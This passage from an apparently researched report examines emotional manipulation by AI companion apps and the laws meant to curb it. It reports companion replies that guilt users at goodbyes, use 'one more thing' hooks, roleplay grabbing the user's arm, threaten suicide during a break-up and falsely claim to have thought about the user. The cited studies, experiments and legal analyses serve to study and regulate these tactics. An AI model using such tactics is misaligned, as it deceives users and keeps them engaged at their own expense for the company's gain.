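Designers use the term "dark pattern" for interfaces that work against the people using them. Mathur and colleagues compared 19 definitions and found no single concept common to all of them. They propose four ways of judging such designs, one of which is by their effect on individual welfare. By that standard, a dark pattern is any interface that changes how choices are presented in a way that benefits the designer at the user's expense. One familiar type is "confirmshaming", where the wording of a button makes it embarrassing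 to decline an offer, as in "No, I like paying full price".

To count as manipulation, a companion's emotional appeal must interfere with a user's decision, either by making one option feel worse or by giving the user a false belief. The company must also gain something, such as money, data or more time in the app, and the user must lose something, such as money or sleep. Rauh and colleagues use the same definition and add that the designer's intent is irrelevant. This matters for companions because a language model can produce a manipulative line that no employee wrote or approved.

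### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

A goodbye is a good moment to look for such appeals because the user has just announced a decision to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three collections. The share rose with the length of the conversation and sometimes passed half.

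The team then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, which focuses on wellness. A language model played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a ready-made goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and judged which ones were manipulative. (The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but no actual users took part.)

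Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. Flourish produced none. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the character. In 13% of them, the character tried to restrain the user, for instance by grabbing their arm.

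The differences between apps are hard to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may be possessive because their creators wrote them that way. Replika has no catalogue of user-made characters, so its 31% is better evidence about a company's own product. The result for Flourish suggests that a companion can be supportive and still let people leave.

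### How much longer people stay

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion, again called Jessie, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one goodbye and the reply to it, then rated on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

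| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't given an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
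| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than Jessie's friendly farewell, which wished them a calm and peaceful day. An AI companion can evidently say goodbye kindly without making people stay.

The researchers describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase, but the multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote more after the friendly farewell. In absolute terms, the promise of "one more thing" added about three messages and 80 seconds. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, and people with their own reason to leave might be harder to delay. On the other hand, participants had only just met Jessie. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the same promise worked as well after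 five minutes of conversation as after 15.

People stayed after the promise of "one more thing" because they were curious, and after the other replies partly because they were angry and wrote back to object. They weren't enjoying themselves more. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant was polite, including one who assured the pleading Jessie that she had "been more than enough".

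The curiosity hook is the most effective of the five replies. It is also the hardest to judge, because friends often say "one more thing" at the door and the delay is short. But a friend has something in mind, whereas a language model has nothing to tell the user until it generates its next reply. The hook therefore gives the user a false belief to delay their departure, and an app that sells advertising profits from the extra time. It meets the test for a dark pattern, although the user loses very little each time.

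Companies have little commercial reason to give up this tactic, because it didn't make readers more inclined to quit the app. Pleading and physical restraint did, so the crudest tactics may drive customers away. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay once they sense an intent to manipulate, which fits the view that manipulation works best when nobody notices it.

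### Affection as a sales technique

Rauh and colleagues examined whole apps instead of a single moment. In November 2025, one researcher tested Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Following a fixed script, the researcher created a character, tried the features, bought in-app currency and a subscription, and then cancelled. The researcher also stayed away for periods of 4 and 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. Team members watched the recordings and marked everything they considered a dark pattern or a human-like feature. Two people independently marked each recording of the later stages.

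| App | Missing or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices | Other dark patterns | Human-like features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 |

Much of this is ordinary hard selling. More than half of the skewed choices were lopsided layouts, often with a large "subscribe" button next to a small X. These layouts have nothing to do with companionship. The human-like features aren't dark patterns by themselves. The "other" category required the most judgement, and the two annotators disagreed about 12% of its entries, twice the average rate.

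The more distinctive findings concern how apps use the relationship to sell things. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign the relationship a level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". In Paradot, users earn "relationship points" towards the next level. Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. Paradot tells users that their character is forming memories of them, but users who click to read the memories get an offer to upgrade. The memory offer comes close to pure manipulation for profit, because the app creates an emotional interest and reveals the price only after the user has acted on it.

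The researcher also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character wrote "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the researcher deeply. Replika's asked why. HiWaifu's tried to make the researcher feel slightly guilty but then walked away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression. These are single replies, so they can't show how each app usually responds.

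### Companions that resist a break-up

Leaving a companion for good is harder than ending one conversation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) examines how AI partners behave, again using interviews with 16 young adults and excerpts from some of their chats. It uses the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that serve the product rather than the user by exploiting people's impulse to build and maintain relationships.

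In the clearest commercial example, one woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her during an argument, and she had to win him back. This quickly used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more. The company made money from the quarrels, but her account doesn't show whether anyone there planned them.

In the most alarming case, a woman on Character.AI tried to leave a possessive character who insulted her and told her what to wear, and he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real but was frightened enough to avoid AI relationships afterwards. A user had created the character and based him on a mentally ill figure from a book the woman didn't know, so the threat may have come from the role and not from an attempt to retain customers. Character.AI could still have blocked it, and Chen and Hiniker recommend safeguards against this behaviour.

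A false story doesn't always harm the user. One autistic man's AI companion claimed to be autistic too and to have had a family who resented it. He said this shared experience helped his mental health and the app was worth the $40 he paid. The company profited from the invented past, but it is hard to identify any harm to him.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. Their evidence is what users remembered and chose to share, so it can show how a companion behaved but not what its maker intended. The sample is also too small to show how often companions try to hold on to users during break-ups.

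### The urge to give care

De Freitas suggests why people might find a distressed companion hard to leave. Users who are attached to a companion turn to it for comfort. If it also seems lonely or afraid of being abandoned, it may arouse what psychologists call caregiving, the urge to comfort someone who is upset. Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort while feeling that they are deserting someone in need.

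One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him. She kept swearing that she did but never convinced him, and she came to believe that an AI companion might need company more than its user does.

The goodbye experiment provides little support for the theory. Jessie's plea "I need you!" was the least effective of the manipulative replies, and guilt didn't explain the effect of any of them. But De Freitas predicts that such pleas work better on people who are already attached, and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so the result doesn't refute the prediction. To test it, researchers would have to deepen some participants' attachment before the companion shows distress.

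The theory also predicts that some users see less of other people because they give their care to the AI, not only because it comforts them. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible, along with adolescents. If the theory is right, designers could remove displays of distress when users leave and keep the patience and availability that make a companion comforting.

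### Laws against manipulative design

American state laws on manipulative design mostly protect minors. Of the 12 laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, ten place extra duties on companies whose users are minors. Companies must generally take "reasonable measures" against manipulative or engagement-maximising features, such as points and rewards. They must also try to prevent emotional manipulation and dependency, for example by stopping a bot from discouraging children from asking adults for help. Connecticut's law is stricter and forbids companies from offering minors a companion if they can reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Nine of the 12 laws take effect only in 2027. New York has added a list of features banned for minors since that comparison.

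Paradot's relationship points are an obvious target for a rule against rewards. A line such as "one more thing" is harder to classify, because a company could argue that it took reasonable measures even if its model sometimes produces such lines. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes a California bill, SB 300, that also contained measures against manipulative engagement techniques and emotional dependence. The bill cleared a state Assembly committee in August 2026.

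The European Union's AI Act protects adults too, but sets a high threshold. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if these aim to distort people's behaviour, or actually distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

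An 80-second delay falls far short of significant harm. The Act's preamble recognises harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could argue that a companion caused such harm by keeping a user from sleeping night after night. But De Freitas and colleagues measured only one goodbye per person, and nobody has yet shown what a year of such replies does to users. Rauh and colleagues leave open whether the dark patterns they found fall under Article 5. Loneliness isn't on the Act's list of vulnerabilities, although a lawyer might argue that it counts as a social situation.

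Consumer law may be a better fit. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make consumers buy something they wouldn't otherwise buy. It doesn't require significant harm, so a regulator could apply it to a companion that pleads with a user not to cancel. The European Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer protection online. Rauh and colleagues want the act to extend the EU's list of unfair terms and practices to generative AI, including companions. China's rules are more direct and give users a right to exit.

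The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever the customer's age. In January 2025, three organisations filed a complaint with the FTC against Luka, the maker of Replika. Mills reports that the complaint alleged fake testimonials, manipulative sales tactics and designs that took advantage of users' vulnerabilities. The FTC doesn't have to act on such allegations.

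In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry of its own and ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about their companion chatbots. The inquiry is a study and doesn't accuse the companies of breaking the law. No findings appear to be public yet. A year later, the agency confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*. It declined further comment, so it is unclear whether that investigation covers companionship.

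The closest precedent comes from online dating. In 2019, the FTC sued the owner of Match.com for using fake expressions of romantic interest to sell subscriptions. As Chen and Hiniker recount, the company is now under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. But Match.com's customers thought a real person liked them, whereas most companion users know they are talking to software. A case against a companion app might therefore have to rely more on unfair pressure than on deception.

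### Three borderline cases

Suppose Lena says goodnight to Adam, her AI companion. He answers "I'll miss you" once, and she closes the app. By the test for dark patterns, this isn't manipulation, because the remark is a conventional courtesy that doesn't delay her or leave her worse off, though a legislator may object that software doesn't miss anyone. It would be manipulation if the app showed the line whenever she tried to leave before midnight, because the company had found that it kept people talking for another ten minutes.

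A month later, Lena's subscription is about to expire, and "I'll miss you" appears beside a large "Renew" button. The words now make refusing feel like rejecting Adam, much as confirmshaming makes it embarrassing to decline a discount. Some users will pay for a month they would otherwise have skipped. Knowing that Adam is a program may not protect Lena, since people who knew Jessie was a program were still polite to it. Lena loses nothing if she wanted to renew anyway, but a regulator should judge the screen by its effect on everyone who sees it.

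It is less clear whether thanking a user after she has paid is manipulative. Rauh and colleagues' annotators disagreed about a character that expressed gratitude for a purchase. The thanks come too late to affect that purchase but may encourage the next one.

In the third case, Lena writes in Adam's description that he should be jealous and sulk when she leaves, because she enjoys the drama. The annotators also disagreed about a similar case, in which a bot steered an innocent conversation towards sex after the user had set it to be "flirty". Adam's sulking is part of a story that Lena wrote, so it doesn't subvert her judgement. But her request covers only the story. It doesn't allow the company to have Adam plead with her on the cancellation page, and it should end as soon as she says, outside the story, that she wants him to stop. Someone who picks a ready-made character without knowing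 that he is possessive, as the woman on Character.AI did, hasn't agreed to this behaviour.

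## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

A disclosure is a notice that the user is dealing with an AI system and not a person. It is the mildest limit lawmakers have placed on AI companions, because the character can keep its name, voice and affectionate manner. All 12 state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require a disclosure.

The argument for disclosure assumes that people who talk to a human-like system come to believe, or half believe, that they are talking to a person, and that this mistake makes them attached to it. If a notice corrects the mistake, it should also weaken the attachment. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) states the first assumption strongly, saying that the human mind naturally infers that "something that can talk must be human". Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House's version of the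 state's law, applies similar reasoning to minors. Its findings warn that companions may blur the line between human and artificial interaction and so lead to emotional dependency.

### What the laws require

New York's 2025 law requires a "clear and conspicuous" notification that the user is not communicating with a human. New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires the notice at the start of an interaction, though companies needn't show this opening notice more than once a day. They must repeat it at least every three hours while an interaction continues. Lena, who talks to Adam for 50 minutes a night, would see one notice each evening. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear how often a company must notify someone who sends a few messages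 every half hour all day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to tell adults that a companion is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing it is human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is interacting with AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. According to the bill summary published by CalMatters (2026), SB 1119, which became law in September 2026, deletes these extra duties for minors and introduces a broader set of child-safety rules.

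Gluck and Fryc, in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, list how often each state requires notices:

| States | All users | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | No separate interval |
| Connecticut, Georgia, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| Hawaii | Notice without a set interval | Every hour |
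| California (under SB 243), Idaho, Nebraska | Notice without a set interval | Every three hours |
| Oregon | Notice without a set interval | Reminder to take a break every three hours |

Only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. (China's rules use an interval of two hours.)

Washington also regulates what the companion may say. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states apply this rule only to minors. The House's version also covers any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. A companion could break that rule unprompted, for instance by mentioning its childhood. The rule could also interrupt fiction that an adult has chosen, because the text makes no exception for human characters. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that consumers will be able to sue under the state's consumer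 protection law.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must ensure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Users must receive this information by their first interaction, and the article sets no interval for repeating it. The provider of a companion app sold as "your AI friend" could argue that the exception applies.

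### Most users already know

Few people seem to mistake a chatbot for a human, which is the error a notice is supposed to correct. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Some participants saw a prominent AI label and others saw none. When asked afterwards who they had been talking to, 98% to 99% of each group said an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

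People in an online study may be quicker than others to suspect a chatbot. But users of companion apps have even better reasons to know they are talking to a machine, since they have usually downloaded a product advertised as AI and have often written the character's description themselves.

Some people can still mistake a chatbot for a person, such as a Linky user who gets a message from an unknown sender. A young child or an adult with dementia may not understand what the app is. A notice informs these people if they can understand it, and a ban on chatbots claiming to be human protects anyone who becomes unsure and asks.

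California's condition fits this evidence better than New York's fixed schedule because it requires a notice when users would learn something from it. Its weakness is that each company decides whether its own product would mislead a reasonable person, at least until someone sues. Washington avoids that problem by requiring the notice in every case, but many users will then get notices that add nothing to what they already know.

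### Attachment without a mistake about identity

Even if more users mistook the AI for a person, that mistake might not be what made them attached. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, all participants knew that they were talking to an AI. The warmer versions still raised every measure of attachment, including how comfortable people felt sharing personal information and how much they relied on the chatbot between sessions. Talking about emotional subjects instead of policy raised reliance by almost 9 points on a 100-point scale and comfort with sharing by almost 7. Since every group knew it was talking to an AI, these differences must have a different cause.

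Users can know that they are conversing with a computer and still feel that they are talking to "someone". *Beyond humanism*, a study of relationships between people and chatbots, describes this experience among today's users. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew that ELIZA was only a program, is an older example.

People might still become more attached to a companion if they took it for a human, since Rubin and colleagues found in experiments on empathy that people valued expressions of shared feeling more when they thought a person had written them. But that is a reason not to pass off software as a person, which few companion apps do.

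### What a notice changes

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is the most direct recent test of a notice in a live conversation. The researchers ran it in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Each participant stated their view on one of 60 policy issues, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot, and stated their view again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade participants with facts and evidence without revealing this aim.

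The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no notice, an AI label, or the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions. The label appeared on a card before the conversation and in a banner throughout it.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

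The label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, or to how manipulative they found it, even though 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it correctly. Revealing the instructions halved the persuasive effect. People who saw the instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as about 5 points colder, but they didn't leave sooner and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 against 3.0).

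This experiment involved one short conversation about politics with a chatbot that participants had no reason to be attached to. No published experiment appears to have tested notices inside a companion app, so it is unknown how they affect users' attachment, the time users spend or their belief that a character has feelings. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also calls the effectiveness of California's safeguards unclear.

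Still, the experiment suggests that a companion's notice would be more useful if it told users something they don't already know. Adam's app could state that he has instructions to express affection, or that the company tested his goodnight messages to see how long they kept people talking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that such a notice may lose its effect as people get used to it, and that it depends on the company's honesty. They therefore want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit. The experiment measured how strangers reacted to a political campaign, and someone who has talked to Adam for a year may react differently.

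The way a company delivers a notice may matter too. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers in finance, medicine and AI, suggests that people may take a warning such as "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of honesty. That warning is about accuracy, but a notice that the character is an AI could have the same effect if the character gives it. New York's law allows the notice "either verbally or in writing" and doesn't specify who must give it. Adam could meet the requirement by telling Lena that he will always be honest with her and that he is an AI, and this might also make her feel closer to him.

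### Reminders and isolated users

In a February 2026 opinion paper, public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo warned that repeatedly reminding users they are talking to a machine could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder that the listener is a machine might encourage the closeness it is meant to prevent.

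The two researchers also expect reminders to hurt users. Some users draw comfort from a companion and are sad that it isn't human, and Laestadius warns that reminding an isolated person of this "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". The researchers fear that, in the worst case, a person in crisis might think of suicide as a way to join the companion. They cite the final message of a young person who expressed that wish. The message shows that the idea can occur to someone, but not that a reminder prompted it.

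Reminders could plausibly upset users even if they tell them nothing new. A widow knows that her husband is dead, but she would still not want an app to mention it every three hours. The claim that reminders increase attachment is more speculative, because it is inferred from two findings about confiding and not from a test of a reminder.

The paper seems to have no published reply, although others had already argued the opposite. An opinion article in the science magazine Undark (2025) called for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations that the user is chatting with an AI system and that it has clear limits. The concern was chatbots that take on the work of a therapist. Someone relying on a chatbot to get through a crisis may need a reminder that it can't send help. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject reminders altogether. They want research on when to send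 them and when to pause them, and think they may do less harm in less intense conversations.

If the notice repeats every three hours, most users will rarely see a repeat. Those who do will be people who talk for hours at a stretch, including some of the dependent users legislators want to reach and some of the isolated users Laestadius worries about. New York's law makes no exception for users in distress. It also requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so a person could receive a hotline number and, a minute later, a routine reminder that they are not talking to a human. Letting companies postpone the reminder in that situation would do little harm, since the user has already seen one at the start.

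### Whether it is a person and whether it cares

A companion can deceive its user about its identity, by passing for a person, or about its inner life, by seeming to care. The notices in force address identity, but companies advertise companions largely for their inner lives. Replika's website, for example, has described its product as "The AI companion who cares". A user can believe both that the companion is an AI and that it cares. According to *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of research on chatbots that encourage exercise, participants in many studies took a chatbot's conversational cues as evidence of emotional or social capacities.

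Suppose Lena opens the app one evening and a banner tells her that she is not communicating with a human. She tells Adam she had a horrible day and asks whether he noticed she was gone. He answers that he thought about her all through her lecture. When Lena points out that he is a program, Adam says he knows he is an AI and still worries about her when she's not there.

The banner is accurate and Adam has confirmed it, so the exchange meets New York's notice requirement. It probably complies with Washington's ban too, because expressing worry about someone isn't claiming to be human. If Lena believes everything Adam says, she will understand that he is a machine but be mistaken about what happened during her lecture. The model behind Adam received no input from her during that time, so it generated nothing. His claim to have thought about her is therefore false, whether or not machines can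 have feelings.

Lena may also enjoy the line as fiction without believing it, as some people with AI partners do. A notice would then have no false belief to correct, though she may be just as attached.

An earlier New York bill, State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have required a notice in large bold capitals that the companion is a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law leaves out the statement about emotion, although Campos-Castillo attributes the phrase to it in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026). Such a statement would contradict what Adam tells Lena, but it would also commit the state to a general claim about machine feelings that some philosophers dispute. A narrower notice, that Adam doesn't think about Lena between conversations, would be easier to defend.

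Nobody has tested whether either wording would change what users believe. The difficulty with both is that Lena would read one line from the company each evening and then 50 minutes of messages from Adam, some of which contradict it.

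## Banning human-like features for minors

A notice that a companion is a machine doesn't stop it from professing love to users. Some lawmakers have decided to also restrict what companions can say to users under 18. New York's second companion law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, has the most detailed list of what a chatbot may not do.

### Why the limits start with children

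Parents and legislators already make choices for children that they couldn't make for adults, for example about alcohol and gambling. Supporters of a law that bans romantic AI companions for adults have to explain why the state knows better than the user, but few people ask for that explanation when the ban covers only minors.

Supporters also argue that teenagers are easier to harm. In the New York State Senate's announcement of the bill, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, the National Alliance on Mental Illness points out that most mental health conditions begin by young adulthood and that adolescents' brains and identities are still developing. The group also accepts that some AI tools can help when people use them responsibly.

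There is little direct evidence about minors. The longer trials of companions and warm chatbots recruited adults, so they can't show whether a 15-year-old becomes attached faster or finds it harder to stop. Most of what researchers know about teenagers comes from surveys and users' own accounts. The case for limits is therefore largely a case for caution: a needless ban would keep a teenager from a fictional character for a few years, while a harmful companion might do lasting damage. That reasoning is weaker if companions also help some teenagers through a crisis.

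It has nevertheless persuaded many legislators. Gluck and Fryc count nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. More than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners endorsed New York's bill, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group that supported it, and the State Assembly passed it unanimously.

### What the lawsuits allege

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the company had designed its characters in a way that made him emotionally dependent, that they had sexual conversations with him, and that the app failed to get him help when he mentioned suicide. Character.AI contested the claims. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of them to proceed, assuming, as judges do at that stage, that the alleged facts were true. In January 2026, Character.AI and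 Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and those of families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They didn't disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the app had contributed to the boy's death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. They allege that it became his closest confidant and normalised his suicidal thoughts. Gioino (2026) reports in *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* that they also allege it brought up suicide far more often than he did. OpenAI has denied responsibility, and no court appears to have decided the question. LaCasse reports that at the signing ceremony Hochul shared a letter from a Californian mother whose son had died at 16, and alleged that a chatbot was "actively encouraging him to end his own life".

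States have also sued AI companies. Kentucky's attorney general filed the first state lawsuit against an AI companion company, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. At least eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or the authorities, Gioino reports. OpenAI responded that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them.

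If the allegations are true, they are a strong argument for prohibiting replies that encourage self-harm or secrecy. They are a weaker argument for prohibiting compliments or opinions, because a lawsuit covers everything a chatbot did with one person and can't separate the effects of each behavior. The Raine case involves ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as a companion, so it helps explain why New York chose to cover general-purpose assistants.

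### New York's twelve unsafe features

The enacted text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features", eight of which concern human-like behaviour or companionship. The examples in the table are invented.

| A chatbot may not | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a human or living individual or character, or has human emotions | "I was so nervous for you today" |
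| Imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them | "As your coach, I expect more" |
| Present replies as its personal opinions or as emotional appeals | "Personally, I'd break up with him" |
| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | "Nobody has ever written a better essay" |
| Raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt | "You seem sad tonight. What's wrong?" |
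| Use health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session | "Is your anxiety any better this week?" |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | "There's a real heart behind this screen" |
| Have any other companion-like or deceptive feature that the attorney general prohibits by regulation | Depends on the regulation |

The other four prohibitions would be hard to oppose in any product for children. A chatbot may not promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse. It may not produce sexually explicit material or encourage children to keep conversations secret, isolate themselves or avoid help from adults. It also may not optimise engagement at the expense of its own safety rules.

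*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo for the bill describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. The law clearly covers a companion that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" It may not cover "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the reply that kept people talking longest in the goodbye experiment. This is because that reply hardly mentions a feeling or a relationship, and the engagement clause applies only if a reply also overrides a safety rule.

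There are narrow exemptions for customer service and for technical or research assistance, and systems that a business uses internally are also exempt. Companies that are not exempt face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general can also seek damages and ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

The law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If every prohibited reply counted as one, 100 such replies could cost a company up to $2.5 million. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, is concerned that one unexpected reply might be enough to make a company liable.

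The legislature made the flattery clause stricter while the bill was under debate. The January version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), treated flattery as unsafe only if the chatbot put it above the user's safety. The enacted law drops that condition, so it also covers harmless compliments. The legislature softened the bill in other respects. The January version would have let injured people sue for punitive damages and made companies that develop chatbots liable alongside those that offer them to users. The Business Council objected to both provisions, and the legislature removed them.

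### Who gets the restricted version

A company may offer the twelve features only if it doesn't know that the user is a minor and has used an accepted method to determine that the user isn't one. All other users must get the restricted version, including those whose age the company hasn't checked.

| Situation | Version the company may offer |
|---|---|
| The company knows that the user is 16 | Restricted |
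| The user has given no age | Restricted |
| The user claims to be 25, and the company hasn't checked | Restricted |
| An accepted check indicates that the user is an adult | Full |
| A 16-year-old passes an accepted check, and the company doesn't know it | Full |

The Business Council called the bill contradictory because it protected only users a company actually knew were minors but required an age check for everyone. The two rules can work together, however, because the check prevents a company from ignoring users' ages, and the knowledge requirement protects a company that checked properly but got a user's age wrong.

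Age assurance means estimating or verifying a user's age. A company might examine an identity document, estimate age from a selfie, or infer it from how someone uses an account. Under New York's law, companies may take a user's word about their age only if the user says they are a minor. Companies must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They may use the information they collect only to check age and must delete it immediately afterward, unless another law requires them to keep it.

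The law refers to the state's rules on social media feeds for its accepted age-check methods. Those rules take effect on 25 January 2027, more than three weeks after the chatbot law. Until then, companies have to use a "reasonable" method that meets the chatbot law's own requirements. The trade association NetChoice sued on 23 November to block the feed rules, as *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports. Even if it wins, chatbot companies will probably still have to check ages, because the requirement to use a "reasonable" method applies whenever the feed rules are not in effect.

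### Study help after a family quarrel

Suppose Ben, who is 16 and has told a general-purpose assistant his age, asks it for help the evening before a chemistry test. He adds that he can't concentrate because he had a fight with his father at dinner. The table applies the law to nine sentences the assistant might write in response.

| Possible sentence | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's start with balancing equations." | Allowed | It is ordinary study help. |
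| "An argument at dinner can make it hard to concentrate." | Probably allowed | It responds to what Ben has just written. |
| "It makes me sad to hear that." | Prohibited | It suggests human emotion. |
| "How do you feel about your dad now?" | Probably prohibited | Ben asked about chemistry, so the question goes beyond a direct response. |
| "I think he was unfair to you." | Prohibited | It is a personal opinion. |
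| "You're a natural at chemistry!" | Probably prohibited | It is flattery, at least if Ben has done nothing to earn it. |
| "Four of your five equations are correct." | Allowed | It is accurate feedback. |
| "You can always talk to me. That's what friends are for." | Prohibited | It implies a personal relationship. |
| "Could you talk to another relative or a school counsellor?" | Probably allowed | It directs Ben to an adult and doesn't ask about his emotions. |

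The assistant can still teach Ben chemistry, acknowledge the quarrel and suggest that he talk to someone, but it can't present itself as a friend who takes his side. Ben loses little from this if he wants to pass a test. But two of the "probably" rows depend on how a court reads the clause about emotions, so a cautious company might have its assistant ignore the quarrel, which would make it seem colder than the law requires.

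The next afternoon, Ben comes back to revise for another test. The assistant is not allowed to ask whether things have calmed down at home, because that would use personal information from an earlier session and bring up his emotions unprompted. It can probably remind him that he tends to mix up two kinds of number in an equation, since a chemistry mistake isn't obviously a personal matter. If Ben mentions his father again, the assistant can respond to what Ben writes that day.

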